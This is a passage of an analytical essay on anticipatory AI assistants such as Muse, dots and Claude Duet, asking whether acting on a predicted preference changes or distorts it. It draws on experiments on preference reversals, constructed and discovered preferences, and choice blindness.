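# Whether AI that acts on predicted preferences undermines the preferences it predicts

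## Assistants that act before they are asked

An anticipatory assistant is an AI system that starts work or acts for a user without a specific request, based on a prediction of what the user wants. Unlike a conventional chatbot, which waits for a prompt, it has standing access to the person's email, calendar or past conversations and uses them to estimate what the person would like done. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released assistants of this kind in the autumn of 2026.

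Experiments in psychology suggest that people form many of their preferences while they consider, compare or choose between options. An assistant that acts before its user has thought about a matter may therefore be predicting a preference that does not exist yet. Its action may also influence whether that preference develops, and how.

A lot of software acts unprompted without being anticipatory. A phone alarm, for example, goes off at a time the user picked. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), draws the distinction by who makes the decision. On its definition, the system must itself introduce something that its current instructions do not entail, such as a moment to step in, a new subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to some outside action. It must have had an alternative, such as staying silent. It must choose the act based on its beliefs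 about the user's objective and the likely consequences, and it must aim at a benefit that the user endorses. Choosing the wording of an email that the user asked for does not count. An action can still count if it serves a broad goal the user set, because a user who tells an assistant to keep the family calendar in order has not asked for any particular booking.

### What Muse, dots and Duet do unasked

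OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that did research without being asked, drawing on a user's chats, feedback and connected apps, and delivered the results as personalised updates. Similar products released a year later also draft documents, message their users and carry out tasks.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 and OpenAI launched dots on 29 September (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*). Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October (Anthropic, *Release notes*). Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that roughly a quarter used the service on a given day.

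Duet sends a morning briefing and checks the user's connected accounts every few hours. Shao describes it looking for unpaid invoices and drafting reminders without a prompt, then messaging the user when it has finished a task or needs a decision. Anthropic says Duet "comes to you with what needs your attention" and also completes tasks the user assigns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

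According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the user gives a dot a goal, connects apps to it and defines what it can do on its own. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how the user likes to work, and that the user can pause it at any time. Between conversations, the dot looks through the connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools that can look at an inbox but cannot change anything in it. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, both highlight this limit. Since late October, some users have also received unprompted text messages from their dots.

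In OpenAI's examples, dots prepare an action and wait for the user's approval before taking it. An early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he agreed. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that finds that a television the user bought has dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request after the user approves. Purchases work the same way. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a feature called Wallet lets users complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval.

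A smaller OpenAI feature is perhaps the most literal example of predicting what a user wants. Since 9 October, some users of Codex, the company's coding tool, have seen a suggested next message in the box where they type. They can press Tab to accept it, then edit it before sending. Users therefore read a prediction of their own next request before they write anything.

The best evidence for Muse is a user's account. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger who had tested both Muse and dots, wrote that these services monitor the user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, work out what to nudge the user about, and sometimes suggest actions they could take. Siegler stressed the importance of permission, but added that many early adopters already let their agents do certain tasks automatically in the background. Siegler is an enthusiast, and the account doesn't indicate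 how many of the nudges were unwelcome.

The companies' slogans claim much more. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* uses the phrase "built to handle everything", and the company also promises finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". Users can check whether the functions described in release notes and help pages exist, but nobody could check a claim to handle "everything". The December announcement also says that dots "get things done your way", which assumes that the user already has a way of doing the task, as is probably true for an overdue invoice.

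### The seaside flat

CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among the jobs that OpenAI says a dot can do. Suppose Anna has an anticipatory assistant with access to her calendar and email, and has given it permission to make refundable bookings below a certain price. The assistant finds a free week in June and receipts showing that she rented a flat by the sea in four of the last five summers. Before Anna has thought about the week, it books a seaside flat and sends her a message. This invented case goes further than OpenAI's own examples because the assistant spends money before asking her. Technology already on sale could do this if users gave it broader permission.

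The assistant followed a loop that Tang and colleagues set out formally. It first gathers context, here the calendar and the receipts. From these it forms a belief about things it cannot observe directly: the user's goals and preferences, how urgent the need is, whether this is a good moment to interrupt, and what the user would endorse in the long run. The belief is a set of probabilities, for example an 80 per cent chance that Anna would choose the sea.

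Next, the assistant scores the possible actions. Tang and colleagues distinguish four modes: staying silent, asking, assisting (with a suggestion or draft that the user can reject) and acting. The score is the benefit to the task plus the user's long-term benefit, minus penalties such as those for interrupting and asking. The assistant intervenes when the best permitted action scores higher than staying silent.

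Some made-up numbers show how this can favour booking. A flat that suits Anna is worth 100 points, an unwanted booking is worth −100, and silence is worth zero. Booking at once is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Asking loses 5 points for the interruption and carries a 30 per cent risk that someone else takes the flat before she replies, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 51. The assistant therefore books the flat, and with these values it would do so whenever the chance that she would choose the sea exceeds about 73 per cent. The calculation omits whatever it may be worth to Anna to make up her own mind. A designer could include this under long-term benefit, but would have to decide how large it is.

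Tang and colleagues keep permission out of this calculation, in a separate ledger that only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change. An assistant may guess that Anna would be willing to let it book, but it may not treat that guess as consent. Here Anna did give permission and the booking stays within it, so whatever is troubling about the case is not a breach of authority.

Last, the assistant reads her response. Accepting, rejecting, ignoring, correcting and undoing all count as feedback, and the assistant revises its belief accordingly. Leaving out the permission ledger, the rule is:

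b′(s′) ∝ Z(o, f | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability that the hidden state, which includes Anna's preferences, was s, and b′(s′) is the new probability that it is now s′. T is the probability that the action a moves the state from s to s′. Z is the probability of seeing the observation o and the feedback f if the state is now s′ and the assistant has just done a. The sign ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to one. The action appears in both terms because it can change both the state and the evidence the assistant uses to infer the state.

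### Preference, prediction and alignment

A preference ranks one option above another, so preferring the sea to the mountains is different from liking the sea. Anna may like both. Textbook economics assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either ranks one higher or is indifferent between them. Taken literally, this means that Anna already ranks the sea against the mountains for that week in June, though she has never thought about that week. Some of her preferences do exist in advance. If she always wants an aisle seat and can say so when asked, she has a stored preference, which she holds before facing the options and can recall.

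A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does rather than what the person says. Anna's receipts reveal a preference for the seaside if she chose freely, knew the alternatives, and picked what she ranked highest. But a receipt would look the same if she went one summer only because her sister had already picked the town.

A predicted preference is a system's estimate of which option a person prefers or would choose. These are the same in everyday cases, such as when an assistant orders Anna's usual coffee, but they may differ for the week in June. Anna may not have a preference yet, even if she would choose the sea when offered the options. That choice could also depend on whether she was browsing flats or looking at a friend's photographs of the Alps. The 80 per cent might describe either what Anna prefers now or what she would choose if offered the options,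 which the booking ensures she never is.

Alignment is the match between an AI system's behaviour and its alignment target, the standard that behaviour is supposed to meet. The target could be the user's instructions, present preferences, or considered judgement, meaning roughly what the user would conclude after informed reflection. When Anna asks for a train ticket to Leeds on Friday, the same booking would usually satisfy all three. She has given no instruction about the June week, may have no preference about it, and has not reflected on it.

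### What "undermine" can mean

Anna reads the message, thinks that the flat looks nice enough, and keeps it. Several different things may have happened.

Perhaps the assistant booked the trip to the sea before she had formed a preference, so she never formed one. Left alone, she would have spent an evening in April thinking about the mountains, a visit to her sister or a week at home, and come to want one of them more than the rest.

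The act may instead have changed her preference. She might have been leaning slightly towards the mountains, or about to start. With the flat in her calendar and its photographs in her inbox, she warms to the sea, and by May she would pick it over anything else. This time she does have a sincere preference, but it differs from the one she would have had if the assistant had done nothing.

The third possibility is that the booking distorts the assistant's evidence without changing Anna's preference. Suppose she would still rather go to the mountains, and keeps the flat because cancelling is a nuisance. The assistant logs an accepted booking and raises its estimate that she likes seaside holidays from 80 per cent to 90. Next year it books with more confidence because of evidence that its own booking helped create.

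An assistant that acts before it is asked can change a user's preference or spoil the evidence of it, and either can happen without the other. Anna may still prefer the mountains while the record wrongly shows that she prefers the sea. Or she may come to love the sea, in which case the record is accurate but the assistant has changed the preference it was trying to predict. To show that an assistant's act changed a preference, a researcher has to compare people for whom an assistant acted with similar people for whom it did not. To show that the act spoiled the evidence, the researcher has to compare what users accept with what they would pick unassisted.

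The update rule can represent two of the three effects. An act that changes the preference works through T. An act that spoils the evidence works through Z, and it does harm when the system treats Anna's acceptance as though its own booking had not influenced it. A preference that never forms is harder to represent, because the model assumes that the hidden state contains the user's preferences. Unless a designer adds "undecided" as a possible value, the assistant will keep dividing its probability between the sea and the mountains.

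A simple wrong guess is a different problem. Suppose Anna has a shellfish allergy and the assistant orders her a prawn salad. The mistake could put her in hospital, which makes it far worse than an unwanted holiday. But Anna already had a settled preference against shellfish, and the order doesn't change it. Her complaint is clear evidence that the assistant can use to correct its estimate. Better data, such as a line in her profile, would have prevented the error. It is much less obvious what data would have helped with the June week, if she had not yet formed a preference about it.

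Many of the jobs that the companies advertise look more like the allergy than the flat. Hardly anyone needs to deliberate over whether to be paid for finished work or get $300 back on a television, and people may be glad to be rid of the chore. But OpenAI's December list also has dots watching for apartments that match the user's "budget and preferences", and people often find out what they want in a home by looking at places and turning them down. Even if an assistant did undermine Anna's preferences, she may not have lost anything, and may be relieved that someone dealt with the summer. It is still unclear how often assistants that act first do any of these three things to their users, and whether an assistant that does them can still count as aligned with the person it acts for.

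## Preference reversals and what it means to construct a preference

Anna's assistant put an 80 per cent chance on her choosing the sea. That number has a clear meaning in textbook economics because the theory assumes that a person's ranking does not depend on how someone asks for it. Anna could choose between the sea and the mountains, name the most she would pay for a week in each, or rate both out of ten, and the same holiday should rank first. This assumption is called procedure invariance. Since the late 1960s, psychologists and economists have tested it mostly with small gambles, which have few features, all controlled by the experimenter.

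### One pair of bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one. The safe bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost the same:

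- Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Some people will prefer the near-certain $4 and others the chance of $16, and neither group is making a mistake. Suppose Ben chooses the safe bet. An hour later, the experimenter shows him the bets one at a time, tells him he owns a ticket to play each, and asks for the lowest price he would sell it for. Ben wants $3.88 for the safe bet and $7.50 for the long shot. His prices are typical of the first experiment, in which students' selling prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for safe bets and $3.56 above it for long shots.

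This is a preference reversal, a change in which of two options a person ranks higher when only the method of asking changes. Ben's answers cannot all come from one ranking. A truthful selling price is the sum that he finds exactly as good as playing the bet. Writing ~ for "exactly as good as" and ≻ for "better than", both in Ben's eyes, his answers give:

long shot ~ $7.50 ≻ $3.88 ~ safe bet ≻ long shot

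The chain begins and ends with the long shot, so the long shot would have to be better than itself. One way to avoid this contradiction is to say that Ben doesn't prefer more money to less, which nobody believes. Another is to say that his preferences are not transitive, so he can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Or his price and his choice may not express the same preference, in which case procedure invariance is false.

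In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates made imaginary choices between pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and later named an imaginary price for each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them reversed that preference every time, asking a higher price for the long shot. Reversals in the other direction were rare, and 144 students never made one. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern, because the students had marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and their preferences were just as strong in the choices they later reversed as in those they didn't.

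People also make slips, so two sets of answers will never agree perfectly. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether slips alone could explain the reversals. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p in both tasks, and gives the wrong answer at some fixed rate in each. From the observed proportions they calculated p × (1 − p), which came to 0.295 for the first experiment. That is impossible, because p × (1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, its value when p is one half. And if p is one half, slips should produce both kinds of reversal equally often, whatever the error rates. But 42.5 per cent of the responses combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1 per cent did the opposite.

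In the second experiment, other students named the most they would pay to play each bet. Buyers' bids for long shots are less extreme than sellers' asking prices, and reversals became less frequent, though most students still made more predicted reversals than unpredicted ones. The 49 pairs of bets also varied enough to show that the size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices, while the size of the possible win affected prices but not choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for everything else. A small adjustment from $4 is enough for the safe bet, but people pricing the long shot start at $16 and stop adjusting much too soon.

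In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money with a roulette wheel. They went through each decision three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one, so they had a chance to make their answers consistent. Six of them still reversed their preferences at every opportunity, and five more did so sometimes.

Afterwards the experimenters interviewed 11 of the students and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the safe bet three times but ended up pricing it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 points fewer, and the experimenter could repeat the cycle, which is known as a money pump. Six of the 11 students changed an answer after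 a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. One student said that the value of the long shot had changed for him "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Because the experiment had used only fourteen undergraduates and low stakes, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972; journal version 1973), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, moved it to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where people bet their own money with a professional dealer. The 44 players who finished the game included seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. To reward honest pricing, the dealer used a random counter-offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet at the offer, and otherwise the player had to play it. Players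 who asked too much could miss offers they would have preferred to the bet, while those who asked too little could sell for less than the bet was worth to them.

Players chose the safe bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they put a higher price on the long shot. They made the opposite reversal in 10 per cent of the cases where they chose the long shot.

The casino game also included bets on which players would lose money on average. Someone who enjoys gambling, or who haggles out of habit, may overprice every bet, and that alone might explain the results for good bets. With bad bets, the same overpricing would work against the predicted reversal. Yet in 76 per cent of the cases in which players had chosen the bad long shot over the bad safe bet, they then offered to pay more to get rid of the long shot than to get rid of the safe one. This figure leaves out about a third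 of the answers on bad bets, mostly because players had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one. Lichtenstein and Slovic inferred that the cause was cognitive and had little to do with motivation. Although players could have staked up to $5 a chip, none chose chips worth more than 25 cents, so the casino results may not carry over to decisions with a lot at stake.

### Economists try to explain the effect away

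The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) they listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, strategic haggling and students' suspicion that the original experimenters, being psychologists, were deceiving them. They then designed experiments in which the explanations consistent with economic theory predicted no reversals. Reversals occurred in 56 per cent of safe-bet choices among students paid a flat fee and 70 per cent among those playing for money. Economists have since disputed whether money increased reversals, but it didn't eliminate them. Collins and James (2015) describe the effect as robust to everything that Grether and Plott varied.

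The selling procedure could still explain the reversals. Collins and James note that experimenters usually compare a plain choice with prices given under the random-offer method that the casino dealer used. If people misunderstand that method, or treat the random offer as a second gamble on top of the first, they may name odd prices even though their preferences are orderly.

Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman dealt with this problem in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). Their payment rule depended only on which bet a person priced higher, so nobody had to understand random offers. To tell intransitive choice from bad pricing, they also added a sure sum of money between a person's two prices. For Ben, this could be $5. He now chooses between the safe bet and the long shot, between the safe bet and $5, and between the long shot and $5.

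If he chooses the long shot over $5, $5 over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot, his preferences are intransitive. If he takes $5 over the long shot, he has overpriced the long shot, which he said was worth $7.50. If he takes the safe bet over $5, he has underpriced the safe bet, which he valued at $3.88. Only about 10 per cent of the reversals involved intransitive choices. Overpricing the long shot alone explained about two thirds, underpricing the safe bet alone explained 6 per cent, and both errors together explained 18 per cent.

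People's choices therefore agreed with one another fairly well, but their prices didn't fit those choices. Tversky and colleagues attributed this to compatibility, meaning that people setting a price in dollars give too much weight to other amounts in dollars. The same thing happened without any risk. When they asked about a smaller payment soon or a larger payment years later, people chose the early payment 74 per cent of the time, but put the higher price on the late one 75 per cent of the time. In the casino paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic had already guessed that the effect would extend beyond gambling, for instance to a used-car buyer whose counter-offer depends too much on the seller's asking price.

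This makes it hard to predict what Ben prefers. A system trained on his choices would predict the safe bet, and one trained on his prices would predict the long shot. Each could be excellent at forecasting what Ben does next in the task it was trained on. Tversky and colleagues' results give some reason to trust the choices more, but only because the choices are consistent with each other. We would expect consistency from a true ranking, but it is also easy to produce without one.

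### One option or two

Choosing means looking at two options together, while pricing usually means looking at one. To isolate the effect of seeing options together, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked everyone for a price in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) and varied only whether they saw one option or both. One music dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered about $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one.

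Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a similar case with two politicians. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a drunk-driving conviction. The first did better when people judged the candidates separately, and the second when people compared them.

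Anna is like the people who saw only one dictionary. Her assistant's message shows her only a seaside flat, with photographs. She can tell at once that the kitchen is clean and the view is good, but she can't easily tell whether the price is reasonable or what else she could do that week. If the assistant had sent her a seaside flat and a mountain cabin together, she might have picked the cabin, and neither choice would be careless. The choice she makes by comparing isn't obviously truer to what she wants. Comparing can magnify differences that she would never notice once she was there, since she will take only one of the two holidays.

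### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In all these experiments, the way the question was asked shifted answers in a direction that made some psychological sense. Ariely and colleagues tried to shift answers with a number that carried no information about the products. They showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and had them write down the last two digits of their US social security number. The students said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars, then stated the most they would pay. Some of these purchases were real.

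Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. The digits acted as an anchor, an irrelevant starting number that pulls later estimates towards it. They affected offers for every product but barely changed how similar products ranked. More than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly all valued the better wine above the average one. So the students seem to have known which of two similar products they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

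Ariely and colleagues think that people begin with a wide range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would consider anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine, and says yes to $25 for no particular reason. That answer serves as a precedent. If the average bottle is worth $25, the better bottle must be worth more, and the person keeps all later prices consistent with the first. Someone who saw only the later prices would think they came from firm underlying values. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of an arbitrary first price and consistent later ones "coherent arbitrariness".

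The students may have known little about keyboards, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise, which everyone heard before naming a price. Of 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the researchers first asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and asked the rest nothing. People asked about 50 cents then demanded about 60 cents on average, and those asked about 10 cents demanded about 40. All the groups wanted more money to hear longer sounds, in similar proportions. Their prices did not converge over nine rounds.

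The order of the questions also mattered when the sounds were ten times as long and the pay was raised to match. Some students priced sounds of 100, 300 and then 600 seconds, and others priced them in the reverse order. The first group wanted $5.56 for the 300-second sound and the second wanted $3.65. They disagreed because each group had adjusted sensibly from its own first price, upwards for longer sounds or downwards for shorter ones. The money values were again arbitrary, but the anchors had no effect on where students ranked the noise in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and dropping an ice cream.

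Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating these results. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes work by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List also repeated the noise experiment and reported that they could not replicate it. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) object that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. A more recent experiment with a large sample, using a bottle of wine and an obviously random price, found no anchoring. It would be unwise to expect a random number to triple what people will pay for a keyboard. The evidence for preference reversals is much firmer, since some of it comes from economists who were sceptical of them.

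Coherent arbitrariness is still worth considering, because it would leave a record very like Anna's. Her receipts can't show whether four seaside summers out of five reflect a stable taste or started with a cheap flat that happened to be free one year, after which going back was the obvious thing to do.

### What might exist before the choice

Psychologists describe findings like these by saying that people construct their preferences while weighing the options. This can mean several things, and an anticipatory assistant would be predicting something different under each meaning.

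On the most radical view, no preference exists until the person chooses. Paul Slovic made the best-known case for construction in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), drawing on the reversal experiments. In those experiments, choosing and pricing each push people's answers in a different, predictable direction. If the two methods were imperfect ways of reading a ranking already in Ben's head, we would expect their results to scatter around that ranking. Neither method is obviously the neutral one, and some of the students stood by both answers even though they understood the conflict. Psychologists have since proposed mechanisms for how people construct preferences. Query theory, for example, holds that the order in which people ask themselves questions affects their answer.

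*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports three studies in which people sometimes could not say whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. In one, students who had first considered paying to hear a poetry reading were later more willing to attend for free than students who had first considered being paid. The title refers to Mark Twain's Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to pay to paint a fence.

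If this reading is right about Anna's week in June, the 80 per cent can only be a forecast of what she would choose, and a complete forecast would have to specify which options she would see, in what order, and whether she would see them together. But it is hard to believe that the radical reading is right about every preference. It does not explain why nearly all of the students put the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security number, or why their ranking of annoyances did not change.

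A more moderate reading is that people have stable values but must combine them into a ranking when someone asks for one, and how they are asked affects how they combine them. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found good evidence for this when they asked people to evaluate gambles. Under certain conditions, they could describe people's ratings of a gamble's attractiveness by adding how likely the win felt (its subjective probability) to how good it would be (its utility), and the prices they gave by multiplying the two. The underlying values were the same in both tasks.

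To see why this produces reversals, suppose the safe bet scores 9 for likelihood and 3 for the size of the win, and the long shot scores 4 and 7. Adding the scores gives the safe bet 12 and the long shot 11, so the safe bet is more attractive. Multiplying them gives 27 and 28, so the long shot gets the higher price. Ben's ranking would depend on the question even though he would know exactly how much he cares about the likelihood and size of a win.

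On this account, an assistant could correctly learn how much Anna values quiet, warm water, low cost and time with her sister before she has considered June. But it could not infer her ranking of the options from those values, because she has no single fixed way of weighing them. The assistant has to pick a rule for combining them, and when the options are close, the rule may determine which one ranks higher. Some philosophers would add that even after all the weighing, neither option need be better, since the two may be on a par.

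The most conservative reading is that a preference exists all along and people discover it with practice. Plott, who had tried and failed to explain preference reversals away, proposed this in 1996 as the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people facing an unfamiliar task behave impulsively and somewhat at random, even though they are trying to get what they want. With repetition, feedback and incentives, they come to understand the task and their own wants, and their choices become consistent. Finally, they learn to expect sensible behaviour from others. On this view, a reversal by a student who has never priced a gamble is weak evidence of what the student wants, just as a bad chess move is weak evidence of what a beginner is trying to do.

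Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar, defended a related idea in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He argues that people have inherent preferences, dispositions to like certain things that can lie dormant for years. Someone who tries a dish from an unfamiliar country and loves it at the first mouthful did not construct that liking from the wording of a menu. Simonson also fairly criticizes experiments on construction, which usually pick closely matched options, then vary the context and measure the effect. When options are as close as the bets with expected values of $3.95 and $3.94, inherent preferences can have little influence on the choice, so the design almost guarantees that context will decide it.

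An inherent preference is hard to test for, because the natural evidence is that the person ended up liking the thing, and something about the occasion might have produced the liking. Still, this reading is the most favorable to anticipatory assistants. If Anna has a dormant love of mountain walking, a system with data on many similar people who took up walking might predict it better than she could, before she knew she had it.

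### Does practice uncover a preference or produce one?

If Plott's hypothesis is right, reversals should fade with experience, and in experiments they do to some extent. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied choices and valuations in markets and outside them, varying incentives, repetition and feedback. After five rounds of an auction, people's bids mostly agreed with their choices, and the lopsided pattern of reversals had disappeared. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) put students through a real money pump, and after a few losing rounds hardly anyone still reversed.

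Experience outside the laboratory seems to help as well. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two souvenirs of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Because he assigned the souvenirs at random, about half the people should have wanted to swap. Fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors did, which suggests that they had grown attached to whatever they were given. Nearly half of the professional dealers swapped. People who enjoy trading may be more likely to become dealers, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

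People became more consistent in these results, but they may not have discovered anything about their preferences. A student who keeps losing points can stop the losses by lowering his price for the long shot until it matches his choice, without learning how much the bet appeals to him. In an auction, people can also become consistent by following others. Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in Grether and Cox's experiments moved their bids towards the market price, which reflects what other people have bid.

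A sharper test is to give people different starting values and see whether practice brings them to the same one. Ariely and colleagues tried this by auctioning their unpleasant noise to 53 students in groups of six to eight. In each round, the three lowest bidders had to listen to the noise, and each was paid the fourth-lowest bid. Before starting, the students considered a hypothetical payment of either 10 cents or $1. For a 60-second sound, bids averaged 67 cents in the groups that had considered 10 cents and $2.11 in the groups that had considered $1. Bids within a group drew closer over nine rounds, but the 10-cent and $1 groups did not converge, so the value that group members came to agree on still depended on the arbitrary figure they had considered first.

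If markets generally worked like this, it would seriously undermine the discovered preference hypothesis. But the test depends on the starting figure having a large effect, and other researchers have often found a small one. The auction also taught people little about the noise, since they knew what it sounded like beforehand and the rounds added little except other people's bids. Practice is more likely to uncover a preference when each round teaches people something about their own experience, as when they try several kinds of holiday and remember which ones they were sorry to leave.

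This matters when an assistant takes over the choosing. Anna would still have her week by the sea and find out how she liked it. But she would get less practice at comparing holidays, and if the assistant always booked the sea, she would never find out how she likes the mountains. The more accurate Plott's account is, the more she stands to lose, because on his account she had a preference to discover.

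### Which preferences people are likely to have in store

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, contrast the economists' assumption that preferences already exist with the psychologists' view that people construct them from the task and its context. They report that most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of choice and develop more stable ones with experience. No experiment has sorted ordinary preferences into stored and constructed ones, so any division has to be inferred from what existing experiments have in common.

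Familiarity most clearly separates stored preferences from constructed ones. Anna has ordered and tasted coffee hundreds of times, so she can recall what she likes without working it out. The same is true of her preference for an aisle seat. Repetition alone is weaker evidence of a stored preference, because people also repeat first choices they made for no good reason. The evidence is stronger if Anna has tried the alternatives and gone back to her usual choice.

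The simplicity of the choice also matters. The reversals come from options that are good in different ways, one offering a likely win and the other a large one. When one option is at least as good in every respect, as with the television refund, the method of asking has little effect on which one people prefer. The user may have no stored preference about that refund, but a stored preference for more money over less is enough to predict their choice.

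General values also tend to be steadier than the particular rankings that people build from them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish several layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values, which they regard as relatively persistent. They also write that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". This claim is too strong for Anna's coffee, which she will like just as much however someone asks about it. It is also stronger than the gambling experiments can support, since stating a bad price for a gamble need not change what a person later wants. The claim fits best where people have no settled preference to report and treat their first answer as a precedent for the next.

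One decision often involves both stored and constructed preferences. A person looking for a flat may have a firm budget and know from experience that she cannot sleep above a bar, but have no stored answer to whether a balcony is worth another twenty minutes on the train.

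## Choice blindness

When Anna keeps the seaside flat, her assistant takes her acceptance as a sign that it guessed right. That is reasonable only if she would have noticed a wrong guess and objected to it. Since 2005, psychologists have tested whether people notice and object in what should be an easier case. They ask someone to choose between two options, then secretly hand over the one the person turned down. Often the person doesn't complain. Choice blindness is this failure to notice that an outcome presented as one's own choice is not what one chose.

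### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, told 120 people that they were taking part in a study of choice and facial attractiveness. Each person saw 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women and picked the more attractive face in each pair. For the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, the experimenter used a trick from card magic:

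1. The experimenter shows two photographs, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind each.
2. The participant points to the face they prefer.
3. The experimenter turns both pictures face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the chosen one with a sleeve.
4. About two seconds after last seeing the faces, the participant picks up the card and explains why they chose that face.

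The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter fumbled it. That left 118 people and 354 swaps, of which participants noticed 46 (13 per cent) at once. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick and let anyone who had suspected something look for the swapped faces among their cards. Even counting people who also picked out cards that had not been swapped, participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps.

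Participants who had two seconds to look at each pair gave similar results to those who had five. Those who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps, but never more than 27 per cent immediately. Half the participants saw pairs that independent raters had judged fairly similar and half saw clearly different ones, and this made no difference to how many swaps they noticed.

The participants could tell the faces apart. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. Before revealing the swaps, they described the experiment as a hypothetical one to participants who had voiced no suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84 per cent said they would have noticed.

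### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Each participant explained three swapped choices and three ordinary ones. Raters who did not know which was which found the two sets of explanations equally detailed, emotional and confident. The two sets were also about the same length, with as much laughter and as few blank answers. They differed only in that people questioned their own motives more often when explaining a swapped face, though still only 5 per cent of the time.

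The raters then sorted the explanations of swapped faces into eight categories, from plainly invented to plainly truthful. The plainly invented explanations cited something only the face in the participant's hand had, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said the dark hair was the reason. *Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) gives a pair of earrings as another example. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons. The plainly truthful explanations fitted only the original choice, as when one participant said "because she smiled" while holding a photograph of a solemn face.

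Remarks such as "she has a nice face", which would suit either woman, fell in between. The other categories covered unusually detailed or emotional answers, vague comparisons, expressions of uncertainty, and reflections on the choice itself. The researchers counted an explanation as clearly about one face only when all the raters agreed.

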